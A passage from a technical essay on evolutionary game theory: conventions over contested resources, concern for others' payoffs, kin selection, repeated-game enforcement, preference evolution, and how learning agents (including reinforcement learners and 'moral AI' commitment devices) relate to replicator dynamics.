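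Concern for the other agent doesn't change which one goes without the resource. With C back at 6 and w = 0.5, the intruder values yielding at 2 and fighting at −1.5, so it has a stronger reason to yield than a self-interested intruder does. The owner still prefers to take everything, so it gets 4 and the intruder gets 0. That preference disappears only at w = 1, where Bourgeois is no longer a strict equilibrium.

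Concern for others can also affect which convention is stable when the resource is worth more to one party. In the earlier example, the resource was worth 5 to the owner and 3 to the intruder, and anti-Bourgeois was stable once established. For an intruder who gives weight w to the owner's payoff, taking everything is worth 3 and sharing is worth 1.5 + 2.5w. The intruder therefore prefers to share when w is above 0.6, and an owner who meets an intruder willing to share does best to take everything. Anti-Bourgeois is then no longer stable, but Bourgeois still is. In general, the party with less to gain will take the whole resource only if its gain exceeds w times the other's loss.

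All this holds w fixed. Which preferences would survive selection is a separate question, surveyed by Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*.

### Relatives

Biologists have studied a very similar formula since the 1960s. William Hamilton proposed that animals evolve to act as if they valued a relative's survival in proportion to their relatedness, r, which is 1/2 for full siblings. *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games* (Bergstrom, 2000) writes this "inclusive fitness" as π(x, y) + rπ(y, x), which is the function U with r in place of w.

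Relatives do not need to care about each other for this to work. An animal that inherits a tendency to fight is likely to have relatives who inherited it too, so it meets more fighters than a random member of the population would. Alan Grafen proposed to count this directly, and Bergstrom gives the resulting payoff as

rπ(x, x) + (1 − r)π(x, y)

With probability r the opponent behaves as the animal itself does, and otherwise it behaves like the rest of the population.

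The two formulas agree in the Hawk-Dove game if each animal inherits a probability of fighting. Grafen remarked that inclusive fitness then "amazingly happens to give the correct answer". They agree because, under both formulas, the effect of a slight change in that probability is the change in the animal's own payoff plus r times the change in its relative's. At r = 1/2, with V = 4 and C = 6, both give a stable probability of fighting of 2/9.

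Kinship and caring about others' payoffs lead to different results if each animal is born either a Hawk or a Dove. At r = 1/2, a rare Hawk meets another Hawk half the time and averages 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 4 = 1.5, while Doves get 2. Hawks therefore die out, although the formula for caring players predicts a Hawk share of 2/9. The share of Hawks here is V/C − r/(1 − r), which reaches zero at r = 0.4. So we can't infer the effect of kinship from a weight in the preferences without knowing what the animals inherit.

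The disagreement disappears for the Bourgeois convention. Let C = 2, and suppose a few relatives in a Bourgeois population always fight. They average 1 against each other and 2.5 against everyone else, while the rest of the population averages 2. The fighters earn less than 2 if r is above 1/3, the same threshold as for w. For any V and C, they earn less than the rest if C(1 + r) > V(1 − r). The thresholds match because, with roles, a fighter behaves differently from the others only when it is the intruder, so its own gain and its relative's loss occur in separate meetings and simply add up.

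The effect of relatedness also depends on the cue. *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) modelled "eavesdroppers", which fight an opponent that lost its last contest and yield to one that won. This cue rewards aggression, because eavesdroppers yield to an animal that has just won a fight. Animals generally fought more than in the same model without eavesdroppers. Eavesdropping was most common at intermediate relatedness when the resource was valuable enough relative to the cost of a fight. At very high relatedness, the animals stopped fighting. Here too, the result depended on what the animals inherited. Eavesdroppers could take over the whole population if each animal inherited a fixed strategy, but never if it inherited only a probability of being an eavesdropper.

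### Unequal concern

The closest published stability theorem concerns motorway traffic. Paul, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics for Mixed Autonomy Weaving Ramps*, model a short stretch where cars joining the motorway cross the path of cars leaving it. Through traffic in the lane beside the ramps can stay there or move over. Each car adjusts its choice according to its own delay, weighted by cos θ, and its marginal effect on total delay, weighted by sin θ. That marginal effect already includes the car's own delay, so the weight on other people's delay relative to its own is

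w = sin θ / (sin θ + cos θ)

This is 0 at θ = 0°, 1/2 at 45° and 1 at 90°.

Paul and colleagues proved that for every θ there is one stable split of traffic between the lanes. If each lane has some cars in that split, it is also evolutionarily stable. As θ rises, the split moves from the selfish one towards the one with the least total delay, much as the share of Hawks falls from V/C to 0. The theorem has no role cue, so it determines how many cars give way but not which ones. It also treats every car as responding to the average incentive, which is fine if all the cars are alike but not if only some of them take others' delay into account.

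For traffic that mixes selfish and altruistic cars, Paul and colleagues draw on an earlier analysis of the same ramps. In that analysis, altruistic cars reduced total delay only when their share exceeded the share of cars that would have stayed in the lane if everyone were selfish. Below that threshold, each altruistic car that stayed allowed a selfish one to move over, so total delay did not change.

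The Hawk-Dove game behaves in the same way. In a population where some players have w = 0.5 and the rest have w = 0, with V = 4 and C = 6, the caring players don't reduce fighting if they make up less than a third of the population. They all play Dove, but enough of the others play Hawk to keep the share of Hawks at 2/3. A larger caring group does reduce fighting, but the self-interested players benefit more. When half the population cares, for example, the caring players earn 1 each and the self-interested players earn 1.5.

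People may also care only about their own group. *Altruism in groups* (2014) examines this in a Hawk-Dove game with V = 2 and C = 3. It is stable for everyone in the smaller group to fight and everyone in the larger group to yield if the smaller group is less than a quarter of the population. We can derive that limit by supposing that one member of the smaller group switches to Dove. Against a fellow member, the switcher gains 0.5 and the other gains 2.5, so the group gains 3. Against an outsider, the group loses 1. Fighting is therefore better for the group if its members meet outsiders more than three times as often as they meet each other. Full concern within a group can support a convention that leaves outsiders with nothing when the two groups meet.

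More concern for others can make everyone worse off in some games, and *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) derives general conditions for this. A simple example is a switch from an old standard to a new one. Two users of the old standard get 2 each, and two users of the new one get 4 each. If they use different standards, the new user gets 3 and the old user gets 0. Self-interested users always switch, so everyone ends up with 4. But a user who switches first gains 1 and lowers the other's payoff by 2, so users with w above 0.5 stay with the old standard and get 2. This can't happen in the Hawk-Dove game without roles, because the average payoff rises whenever the share of Hawks falls.

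### A rule that discounts the other party's loss

Now suppose the players care only about themselves, and w is part of a rule. In each meeting, one player can take something, and the other cannot resist. For example, one program might be able to interrupt another's job to run its own. If the player takes, it gains b and the other loses c. If it doesn't, both get 0. The rule is to take if b exceeds w times c.

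A party that gives weight w to the other's loss c takes when its own gain b is more than w times c. At w = 1, it takes only when its gain exceeds the other's loss. At w = 0, it takes whenever it gains anything. At w = 0.5, with b = 0.4 and c = 0.7, it takes because 0.4 is more than 0.35, although the pair loses 0.3 overall.

To see how much such cases cost, let b and c be independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For a given c, the party takes when b lies between wc and 1, which contributes

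(1 − w²c²)/2 − c(1 − wc)

to the joint surplus, the first term being the gain and the second the loss. Averaging over c gives

S(w) = w/3 − w²/6

The average amounts per meeting are:

| w | Taker's gain | Other party's loss | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| **0.25** | 0.490 | 0.417 | 0.073 |
| **0.5** | 0.458 | 0.333 | 0.125 |
| **1** | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

When the taker gives no weight to the other party's loss (w = 0), taking creates no surplus on average and only moves value from one party to the other. Half weight (w = 0.5) achieves three-quarters of the maximum surplus. The surplus lost by discounting is (1 − w)²/6, so the first small increase in weight adds the most, and the step from 0.9 to 1 adds almost nothing. Most of the benefit goes to the party that would otherwise bear the loss. As w rises from 0 to 0.5, that party's average loss falls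 by a third, while the taker's average gain falls by only a twelfth.

Yet no rule with w above 0 survives if self-interested parties meet once and anonymously. A party that takes every time gains an extra w²/6 per opportunity, or 1/24 at w = 0.5. Nobody can punish it, and it does no worse than anyone else when the roles are reversed. A party that lowers its w only slightly also gains, so w can fall in small steps until everyone takes whatever they can. Under the Bourgeois convention, by contrast, an intruder who breaks the rule faces an owner who fights.

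### How much weight can patience enforce?

Two parties who meet repeatedly can punish each other for breaking a rule. Suppose that each is equally likely to have the opportunity to take in each round, that both observe b and c, and that they use a rule with some positive w. If either party breaks the rule, both take at every opportunity from then on, which amounts to w = 0. This threat is credible because neither party can do better by holding back when the other always takes.

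The temptation is greatest when c = 1 and b is just below w. The rule then tells a party to give up a gain of almost w. If it takes anyway, it loses its half of the joint surplus in every later round. The rule holds if the present gain is no larger than that loss:

w ≤ (δ/(1 − δ)) × (w/3 − w²/6)/2

Dividing by w and rearranging gives

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 6/(1 − w/2)

A higher weight w requires more patience, meaning a higher δ. Even a tiny w requires a δ above 6/7, or about 0.86. Half weight requires 8/9, and full weight requires 12/13, or about 0.92. At δ = 0.9, the highest possible w is 2/3, and at that weight the pair gets eight-ninths of the maximum surplus.

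However, such a pair can do better than discounting every loss if it counts losses in full but allows exceptions. Full weight fails at δ = 0.9 only because of a few cases in which giving way means forgoing a very large gain. The parties could instead give way whenever the other's loss is larger than their own gain, unless that gain exceeds 0.73. The greatest temptation is then 0.73, slightly less than the future surplus at stake, and the rule yields 98% of the maximum.

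The equal chance of being the taker matters a great deal. Say that one party gets the opportunity in a fraction q of rounds. It gives up gains more often than it is spared losses if q is large, so it has less reason to keep to the rule. Its condition is

δ/(1 − δ) × ((1 − q)/3 − qw/6) ≥ 1

With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the highest weight this party will accept falls from 2/3 to 2/9. With q = 0.8, it will not accept any positive weight. Patience therefore protects the weaker party least when the same side is usually stronger.

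The parties must also be able to tell when someone has broken the rule. If only the other party knows how much it would lose, it can exaggerate, and the taker can't tell whether the claim is true.

Permanent retaliation deters less if a party that breaks the rule can find a new partner who doesn't know about it. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies this problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each player follows a planned sequence of moves, and the interaction restarts from the beginning as soon as their moves differ. In the paper's example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

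If partners cooperate from the start, a defector gets a payoff of 5 every time. If they begin with one round of mutual defection, a defector alternates between 1 and 5 and averages 3, the same as a cooperator. Very patient players therefore need at least two rounds of defection before cooperation can be stable. Russell and colleagues call these opening rounds a "hazing period" and found that populations tend to end up with longer hazing periods than necessary.

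If the same idea is applied to the taking rule at δ = 0.9, new partners would have to spend 11 rounds taking everything they can before they could sustain even a tiny positive w. For w = 0.5 they would need 21 rounds, after which only 11% of the discounted surplus remains. The threat of starting again deters partners from breaking the rule only because the opening rounds are so unpleasant, and every pair has to go through them, including pairs who never break the rule.

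We also can't assume that δ stays fixed. *Evolving to the Impatience Trap* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2011) models farmers who pay tribute to sheriffs under threat of later punishment. An impatient farmer invests less and so earns less, but sheriffs demand less from its children because they expect the children to be impatient too. This allows impatient farmers to persist for some parameter values, while sheriffs always evolve towards patience. The threat in the taking rule benefits both sides on average, so impatience has no such advantage there. But the farmer example shows that selection need not produce the patience that enforcement requires.

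### Why repeated-game rules are seldom evolutionarily stable

The patience condition makes the rule an equilibrium but not an ESS. In a population where nobody breaks the rule, nobody retaliates, so a newcomer that follows the rule but would never retaliate behaves like everyone else. It earns what they earn, both against them and against other newcomers like it, so the rule fails the second clause of the ESS definition.

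The tie matters because, if such newcomers become common enough, breaking the rule yields more than keeping it. At w = 0.5, a party that keeps to the rule averages 1/16 per round, while one that always takes averages 1/12 against a partner who never retaliates.

The same tie arises in *Evolution of Cooperation*, which sets out the payoffs for a repeated Hawk-Dove game between relatives. When a player who always shares meets one who shares until the other fights, both earn the same amount, whatever their relatedness. The strict equilibria in Russell and colleagues' model avoid this tie because the rules of the game impose the restart. No player has a punishment it could drop unnoticed, and any departure from the agreed sequence immediately affects play.

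Occasional mistakes can break the tie. If parties sometimes take by accident, a partner who never retaliates keeps giving way to someone who now takes everything, and earns less than one who retaliates. But permanent retaliation gives up the agreement's future benefits because of one accident. If there is a 1% chance in each round that a mistake ends the agreement, the highest weight that a pair can sustain at δ = 0.9 drops from 2/3 to a little over half.

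*Interactive Alignment* (2026) models artificial agents that follow inherited principles and enforce them by excluding each other. It finds that a costly norm backed by a duty to punish those who fail to punish does not survive when several mutations can occur together. However many levels of enforcement are added, an agent can drop the last one without losing anything. Suitably designed agents that share with one another and exclude others only when they form a large enough majority do survive, because they don't bear the costs of enforcement while they are too few to make it work.

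## Does selection preserve concern for others' costs?

Players who give weight to others' costs fight less, but their concern may not last if it leaves them with lower material payoffs than their rivals. Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. In this approach, people act on their preferences, and the preferences that lead to higher material payoffs spread. A Dove with w = 0.5 may get some satisfaction from the Hawk's gain, but that satisfaction doesn't give it more offspring or imitators.

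The calculations with V = 4 and C = 6 and the payoffs in the grazing example are illustrative. In the earlier example, where half the population has w = 0.5 and nobody can see a role cue or anyone else's preferences, caring players earn less than self-interested players, so they become rarer until they make up a third of the population. At that point Hawks and Doves earn the same, so the decline stops. The caring minority can persist, but there is as much fighting as if everyone were self-interested.

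Under the Bourgeois convention, players with any w below 1 behave the same as self-interested players and earn the same payoff, so selection favors neither.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) proved in *Evolution of Preferences* that when people meet at random and cannot observe each other's preferences, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs. They also proved that every strict equilibrium is stable. Hidden concern for others' costs therefore can't sustain an outcome that self-interested players would abandon.

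### Visible preferences

Preferences that others can see also affect how those others behave. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, use a game that could describe two herders on a shared pasture. A herder with a animals, whose neighbour has b, gets

a(10 − a + kb)

Each neighbour's animals reduce the other's return if k is negative and increase it if k is positive. Each herder maximises its own payoff plus w times the neighbour's, and both know each other's w. A herder with a negative w is spiteful, meaning it will give up some of its own payoff to reduce the neighbour's.

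Alex Possajennikov showed in 2000 that, among preferences of this form, exactly one weight is evolutionarily stable:

w = k/(2 − k)

The stable weight is 1/3 (altruism) when k = 0.5 and −1/5 (spite) when k = −0.5. Parties to a conflict over a resource usually reduce each other's returns, so in this model visible preferences lead to spite in the cases where concern would be most useful.

To see why, let k = −0.5. Two self-interested herders each keep 4 animals and get 16. A spiteful herder with w = −1/5 keeps about 4.2, and a self-interested neighbour who expects this cuts back to about 3.9. The spiteful herder gets 16.1 and the neighbour 15.6, so spite spreads. Once both are spiteful, neither cuts back below 4 animals, and each gets only about 15.6.

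### Must a stable outcome be efficient?

That result covers only preferences that add some multiple of the other person's payoff to one's own. Dekel and his co-authors allowed every possible preference and proved that if people can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient.

The argument relies on what Arthur Robson called a "secret handshake" in 1990. Suppose a newcomer is indifferent between all outcomes, so that any action is a best reply for it. It can keep 4 animals when it meets an ordinary self-interested herder and earn the same 16. When it meets another newcomer, both can keep 3.3 animals and get 16.7. The newcomers do as well as the existing population when they meet it and better when they meet each other, so the existing population fails the second clause of the ESS definition. The spiteful population fails for the same reason.

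But efficiency does not imply that the parties share the costs. In the Hawk-Dove game, equal sharing and the Bourgeois convention both give an average payoff of 2. So a population could meet the efficiency requirement while every intruder gets none of the resource.

### Charging for complexity

DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that both results depend on which strategies the model allows. A herder could ignore the neighbour's preferences and always keep 4 animals, which would make spite useless as a threat. When they added such fixed actions to Possajennikov's model, no strategy was evolutionarily stable. Self-interested and other-regarding populations could both persist, but newcomers that did equally well could spread by drift.

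They then penalised strategies for complexity. Working out a best reply to each opponent is more complex than repeating one action. With any penalty, however small, the only ESS in a single game is to always play the self-interested equilibrium action. Newcomers with a secret handshake can't invade, because recognising their own kind adds complexity, and the penalty for it keeps their payoff below the existing population's.

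The result can reverse when agents play several games. A player with fixed actions needs a different action for each game, while a player who maximises a single utility function can use the same w in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of 10 players over 30 rounds, with two grazing-type games and a penalty for each distinct action. In one experiment, the players spent half their time in a game where they had almost no effect on each other (k = 0.001), and k in the other game ranged from −0.9 to 0.9. Populations became altruistic when k was strongly positive and spiteful when it was strongly negative. When k was between −0.1 and 0.1, they showed almost no altruism or spite.

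Occasional harsh conflicts were enough to make a population spiteful. Players who spent about a tenth of their time in a harsh game (k = −0.75) and the rest in a milder one (k = 0.05) became roughly as spiteful as those who spent nearly all their time in the harsh game.

These results depend on a fairly high penalty for each separate action, at least a hundred times the penalty for working out best replies. DiGiovanni and colleagues set it just high enough that a population would almost always end up maximising a utility function. They defend the ratio by arguing that an agent develops a general decision procedure once, but has to learn a new rule of thumb for every situation. They also suggest, but did not test, that reinforcement learners trained together might acquire altruism or spite in this way, since training often favours simpler behaviour.

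### When like meets like

Concern can also survive unseen if people tend to meet others who share their preferences, as relatives and neighbours often do. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, let σ be the probability that a rare newcomer meets another newcomer of the same type. Under some technical conditions, they proved that selection favours people who value playing x against y at

(1 − m)π(x, y) + mπ(x, x)

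with m equal to σ. The first term is the person's own payoff. The second is the payoff if the other person did the same, so m measures how much weight a person puts on the question "what if everyone did this?" Alger and Weibull call such a person *homo moralis*.

In the proof, a rare newcomer that plays z in a population that plays x earns (1 − σ)π(z, x) + σπ(z, z) on average. People with m = σ already choose x because z = x maximises this expression, so no newcomer can earn more than they do. Self-interested people maximise only π(z, x), so if σ is positive and this leads them to behave differently, some newcomer can earn more and spread.

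The formula has the same form as Grafen's payoff for relatives, but here it describes what people want. Without role cues, a population with m = 0.5 plays Hawk 2/9 of the time, as does one with w = 0.5. But the two motives can lead to different choices. Users with w above 0.5 stayed with an inferior old standard because the first to switch would hurt the other. A *homo moralis* values switching at 3(1 − m) + 4m, which is always more than the 2 it assigns to staying, so it switches.

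This kind of morality gives people no reason to abandon the Bourgeois convention. If everybody follows it, the average payoff is as high as under equal sharing. A person who always shares in a Bourgeois population would value that choice at (1 − m) + 2m, which is less than the 2 from following the convention for any m below 1. Morality in Alger and Weibull's sense thus reduces fighting when there are no roles, but when people are owners or intruders, it still allows a convention that leaves the intruder with nothing.

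Alger and Weibull take σ as given. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that this leaves the theory incomplete, because preferences influence whom people choose to meet, and those meetings determine which preferences spread.

### Spite in small groups

Harming one rival can greatly improve how well a player does relative to everyone else in a small population, but hardly changes it in a large one. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) applies a version of evolutionary stability that Mark Schaffer proposed in 1988 for finite populations. Under this definition, a newcomer spreads if it earns more than the average of the others, even if it earns less than it would have by conforming. For random pairs in a population of n, this is equivalent to maximising one's own payoff plus w times the opponent's payoff, with w = −1/(n − 1).

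In their model, two equally strong rivals can accept a given division of a prize worth 1 or fight over it. If they fight, each spends resources, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Self-interested rivals would each spend 1/4 and expect to gain 1/4, so they accept any share of at least 1/4. Under selection, the smallest acceptable share is

(1/4) × n/(n − 1)

which is 1/3 in a population of four and 1/2 in a population of two. With only two players, someone offered 0.49 refuses, although the fight uses up the whole prize on average and leaves each with an expected payoff of 0. It is worth refusing because the rival loses 0.51.

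Spite can also destroy an ownership convention. If four animals meet in pairs and all follow the Bourgeois rule, with V = 4 and C = 6, each averages 2 per meeting. If one of them always fights instead, its average falls to 1.5. But the other three each average −0.5 against the fighter and 2 against each other, which gives them only 1.17 overall. The fighter does better than they do, so fighting spreads. At these payoffs, the convention is stable only in groups of more than six.

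Konrad and Morath had governments in mind, and suggest that governments may copy more successful ones. Their result requires success to be measured relative to others in a small group. If the animals in a small group compete for survival with a much larger population outside it, harming a neighbour brings little advantage.

### Selection among learning rules

Selection can also act on how individuals learn. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs of learners who play the same game many times. A learner's strategy sets its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. At each step, a learner considers a small random change to its strategy and keeps the change if it serves the learner's objective.

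A selfish learner keeps changes that raise its own payoff. Under the alternative, "fairness-mediated team learning", a learner usually tries to raise the pair's total payoff when both players earn similar amounts, and to narrow the gap between them when they don't.

McAvoy and colleagues tested both rules in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2. They also used two games with the Hawk-Dove structure. In one, a player gets 4 for taking the resource, 3 for sharing, 0 for yielding and −1 for fighting, so sharing gives the highest total. In the other, taking is worth 9, so the pair does best if one takes and the other yields. The table gives the share of simulations that reached an approximately efficient or fair outcome:

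| | Efficient, two selfish learners | Efficient, one team learner and one selfish | Fair, two selfish learners | Fair, one team learner and one selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 6% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| **Hawk-Dove, sharing best** | 25% | 98% | 27% | over 99% |
| **Hawk-Dove, taking turns best** | over 99% | over 99% | 22% | over 99% |

Two selfish learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma nearly always end up defecting. In the Hawk-Dove games, they often end up with one always taking and the other always yielding, and their starting strategies and chance determine which one takes. A single team learner can change this by first accepting a small loss to raise the joint payoff, then adjusting its strategy so that its selfish partner also gains from cooperating.

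McAvoy and colleagues then let the two learning rules compete under the replicator equation, based on what each earned after a given number of learning steps. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish learning won when learners had fewer than about 20 steps. When they had more than about 60, team learning took over from any starting share. Selfish learners died out in that case because they earned so little against each other, even though a selfish learner never earned less than its team-learning partner.

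Selfish learning was wasteful in the Hawk-Dove game where sharing was best, and it also lost there, given enough learning steps. It could survive where taking turns was best, even though most selfish pairs divided the gains unfairly. This is because the replicator equation depends on average payoffs, and a pair in which the same player always yields earns as much in total as a pair that takes turns.

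The competition included only these two rules, so a third rule might do better than team learning. McAvoy and colleagues also tuned the team learner's tolerance for inequality to each game, though they report similar results when using the same setting for every game.

They compared their simulations with an earlier experiment in which 60 students played 60 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing that their opponent was a computer program. Some faced a "generous" program that never earned more than they did, and others an "extortionate" one that never earned less. Against the strongest version of either program, a student gained a third of a cent for every cent that cooperation added to the program's payoff. Students who cared only about money should therefore have learned to cooperate equally with either program.

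Cooperation started at 31.3% against both programs. By the last three rounds it had risen to 85.4% against the generous program but only to 33.3% against the extortionate one. This difference is consistent with a concern for fairness. A habit of copying the opponent would produce a similar difference, but it would not easily explain why the difference disappeared when participants knew they were playing a computer. The experiment is evidence about how people learn, but it does not show whether selection made them learn that way.

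### When machines make the commitment

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) studies what happens to people's preferences when software can commit them to cooperating. In the model, randomly paired people play a single Prisoner's Dilemma through AI agents. Some people are selfish. The rest are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation and cooperate if they think the other person is likely enough to do so. Nobody can see anyone else's type.

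Each person chooses, at no cost, either a "moral AI" that can only cooperate or an unconstrained one that can also defect. Both sides can see each other's choice. A selfish person could fake a trustworthy manner and then defect, but can't defect after choosing a moral AI.

In Ao and Wu's example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Conditional cooperators also get an extra 3 in satisfaction from mutual cooperation. Without AI, cooperation is possible only if conditional cooperators make up at least half the population. When moral AI is available, some conditional cooperators adopt it and cooperate whenever conditional cooperators make up more than a sixth of the population.

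Suppose conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population. Without AI, everyone defects and gets 1, so the conditional cooperators' share does not change. When moral AI is available, 70% of them adopt it. The average material payoff rises to about 1.3 for conditional cooperators and about 2.1 for selfish people, who can exploit anyone whose AI has to cooperate. The conditional cooperators' share therefore falls towards a sixth. As it does, demand for moral AI disappears, and everyone ends up defecting again.

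The conclusion holds under small changes to the assumptions. If people see the other's AI only half the time, adoption stops when the share of conditional cooperators falls to one-third, instead of one-sixth. If the moral AI lets its user defect 20% of the time, that threshold falls to one-seventh. The occasional chance to defect makes the AI more attractive, so people keep adopting it and selection works against conditional cooperators for longer.

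A right to refuse interactions makes more difference. In one equilibrium, everyone adopts moral AI and declines to deal with anyone who hasn't, so selfish people have to adopt it too and lose their advantage. In other equilibria, however, selfish people still do better. The model is theoretical, and its pessimistic result depends on the AI having to cooperate even when it expects its opponent to defect. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma by making their actions depend on what they read. Such a program could refuse to cooperate with an unconstrained opponent, which would protect its user from the same exploitation.

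## What does theory predict when the agents learn instead of evolving?

Selection changes a population when its members are replaced or copy whoever does well. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) point out in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that copying requires individuals to see what others do and earn. A reinforcement learner needs only its own rewards, so results about evolving populations need not apply to it, although they do for one simple learning rule. The calculations with V = 4 and C = 6 are worked examples.

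### From Cross learning to the replicator equation

The economist John Cross proposed the rule in 1973. A Cross learner chooses each action with some probability. After an action brings a reward r between 0 and 1, the learner moves that action's probability a fraction αr of the way towards 1, where α is the step size, and shrinks all its other probabilities by the same fraction.

We can fit the Hawk-Dove payoffs into this range by adding 1 to each and dividing by 5. The rewards are then 0 for fighting, 0.2 for yielding, 0.6 for sharing and 1 for taking the resource. Suppose a learner plays Hawk with probability 0.70 and α is 0.1. Taking the resource raises that probability to 0.73, yielding lowers it to 0.686, and sharing lowers it to 0.658. A fight leaves it unchanged because the reward is 0.

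Now let πᵢ be the probability of action i and Rᵢ its average reward. The learner takes action i with probability πᵢ, which raises πᵢ by αRᵢ(1 − πᵢ) on average. It takes some other action j with probability πⱼ, which lowers πᵢ by αRⱼπᵢ. Adding these up gives an expected change of

απᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄)

where R̄ is the learner's average reward over all its actions. This is the replicator equation, with one learner's probabilities in place of population shares.

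*Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin) gives conditions under which the learning process itself, not just its average, matches the replicator equation as the learning steps become very small. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015) simulated pairs of Cross learners with a step size of α = 0.001 in three standard games, and the learners followed the predicted paths closely.

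### Two learners who keep meeting

Let p and q be the two learners' probabilities of playing Hawk. As before, Hawk earns 2 − 3q more than Dove against an opponent who plays Hawk with probability q, so the equations are

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2 − 3q)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2 − 3p)

When the first learner plays Hawk with probability p = 0.70 and the second with probability q = 0.60, p rises at a rate of 0.042 and q falls at a rate of 0.024. Each change speeds up the other, because Hawk's payoff to the first learner rises as the second yields more often, and Dove's advantage for the second learner grows as the first fights more often. The first learner ends up always playing Hawk and the second always playing Dove.

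The first learner's average payoff rises from 0.94 to 4, while the second's falls from 0.54 to 0. The second learner always moves towards the action that gives it the higher payoff at the time, but it still ends up in the worse role because its opponent is learning too.

The mixed equilibrium at p = q = 2/3 doesn't hold such a pair. Close to it, the gap between the learners grows in proportion to its size:

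d(p − q)/dt ≈ (2/3)(p − q)

In the limit of small learning steps, the learner that starts out more likely to play Hawk always ends up with the resource, however small its lead. So the prediction in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* of a Hawk share of V/C for self-interested agents does not apply to two learners who keep meeting.

### Where real algorithms depart from the equation

With a large step size (α = 1), a learner that succeeds once as Hawk gets a reward of 1 and plays Hawk with probability 1 from then on. When the two learners start with Hawk probabilities of 0.70 and 0.60, the first becomes the permanent Hawk in about 55% of runs and the second in just over a third. In the remaining 9% or so, the two share so often early on that both stop trying Hawk, although sharing is not an equilibrium.

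Large steps can also make the replicator equation unstable. Suppose the share x of Hawks in a population without roles changes by s × x(1 − x)(2 − 3x) at each step. The share can settle at 2/3 if s is below 3, but at s = 3.2 it overshoots and ends up alternating between about 60% and 76%. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time* (Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez, 2011) found both cycles and chaos in games with only two strategies. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a two-action congestion game in which the continuous equation always converges.

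**Exploration.** A Q-learner estimates the value of each action and updates the estimate after each reward. Under Boltzmann exploration, it chooses higher-valued actions more often, and a "temperature" τ determines how random its choices are. Applied to the Hawk-Dove game, the equation that Bloembergen and colleagues give for such learners becomes, apart from a constant that sets the speed,

dp/dt = p(1 − p)[(2 − 3q)/τ − ln(p/(1 − p))]

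The logarithm pulls p towards 1/2. At τ = 0.5 the learners still take different roles, but not strictly, with one playing Hawk 96% of the time and the other 15%. Above about τ = 0.73 the roles disappear. At τ = 1 both learners play Hawk 57% of the time and earn about 1 each. Together they earn less than the 4 that fixed roles would bring, but the learner that would otherwise always yield is better off.

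**Function approximation.** Many algorithms adjust the parameters of a formula or neural network that produces the probabilities. Even the simplest version, with one parameter per action, changes the speed of learning. If a learner follows the gradient of its expected payoff through the usual "softmax" formula, the first equation becomes

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²(2 − 3q)

This learner moves in the same direction as a Cross learner, but at p = 0.99 it changes about 50 times more slowly, so it can get stuck in an old habit. A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so what it learns as an owner can change what it does as an intruder. The replicator equation doesn't capture this because it treats the two roles separately. The prediction for fixed pairs can still hold for neural networks. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), two networks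 in a symmetric task settled into unequal roles.

The proof that a single Q-learner finds the best policy assumes that its environment follows fixed rules, which isn't true when another agent is also learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a grid game in which independent Q-learners converged in 20% of trials, while Nash-Q, which also tracks the other agent's rewards, converged in all of them. In a game with three equilibria, Nash-Q's success rate fell to between 68% and 90%. This drop matters for contested resources because they usually allow more than one convention.

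The theory can still be useful despite these departures. In *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026), agents choose positions from which to compete for resources, and they move from a symmetric arrangement into clusters when their competitive reach passes a threshold. The threshold for independent Q-learners differed by only 0.01 to 0.02 from that for agents that followed exact payoff gradients, though the Q-learners' final positions were more scattered.

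### Fixed pairs and random partners

Who meets whom matters as much as the learning rule. For Cross learners with small steps, V = 4 and C = 6, there are three main cases:

| Who meets | Where learning leads | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **The same two learners every time** | One always fights and the other always yields | 4 and 0 |
| **Random partners without a role cue** | Two-thirds of all actions are Hawk | 2/3 each |
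| **Random partners with a role cue** | Bourgeois or anti-Bourgeois | 4 in one role and 0 in the other |

When the same two learners always face each other, one gains a lasting privilege. They need no outside cue because each can adapt to its only opponent.

With random partners and no cue, a learner can adapt only to the average opponent. If m is the average probability of playing Hawk and v is the variance of that probability across learners, then

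dm/dt = (m(1 − m) − v)(2 − 3m)

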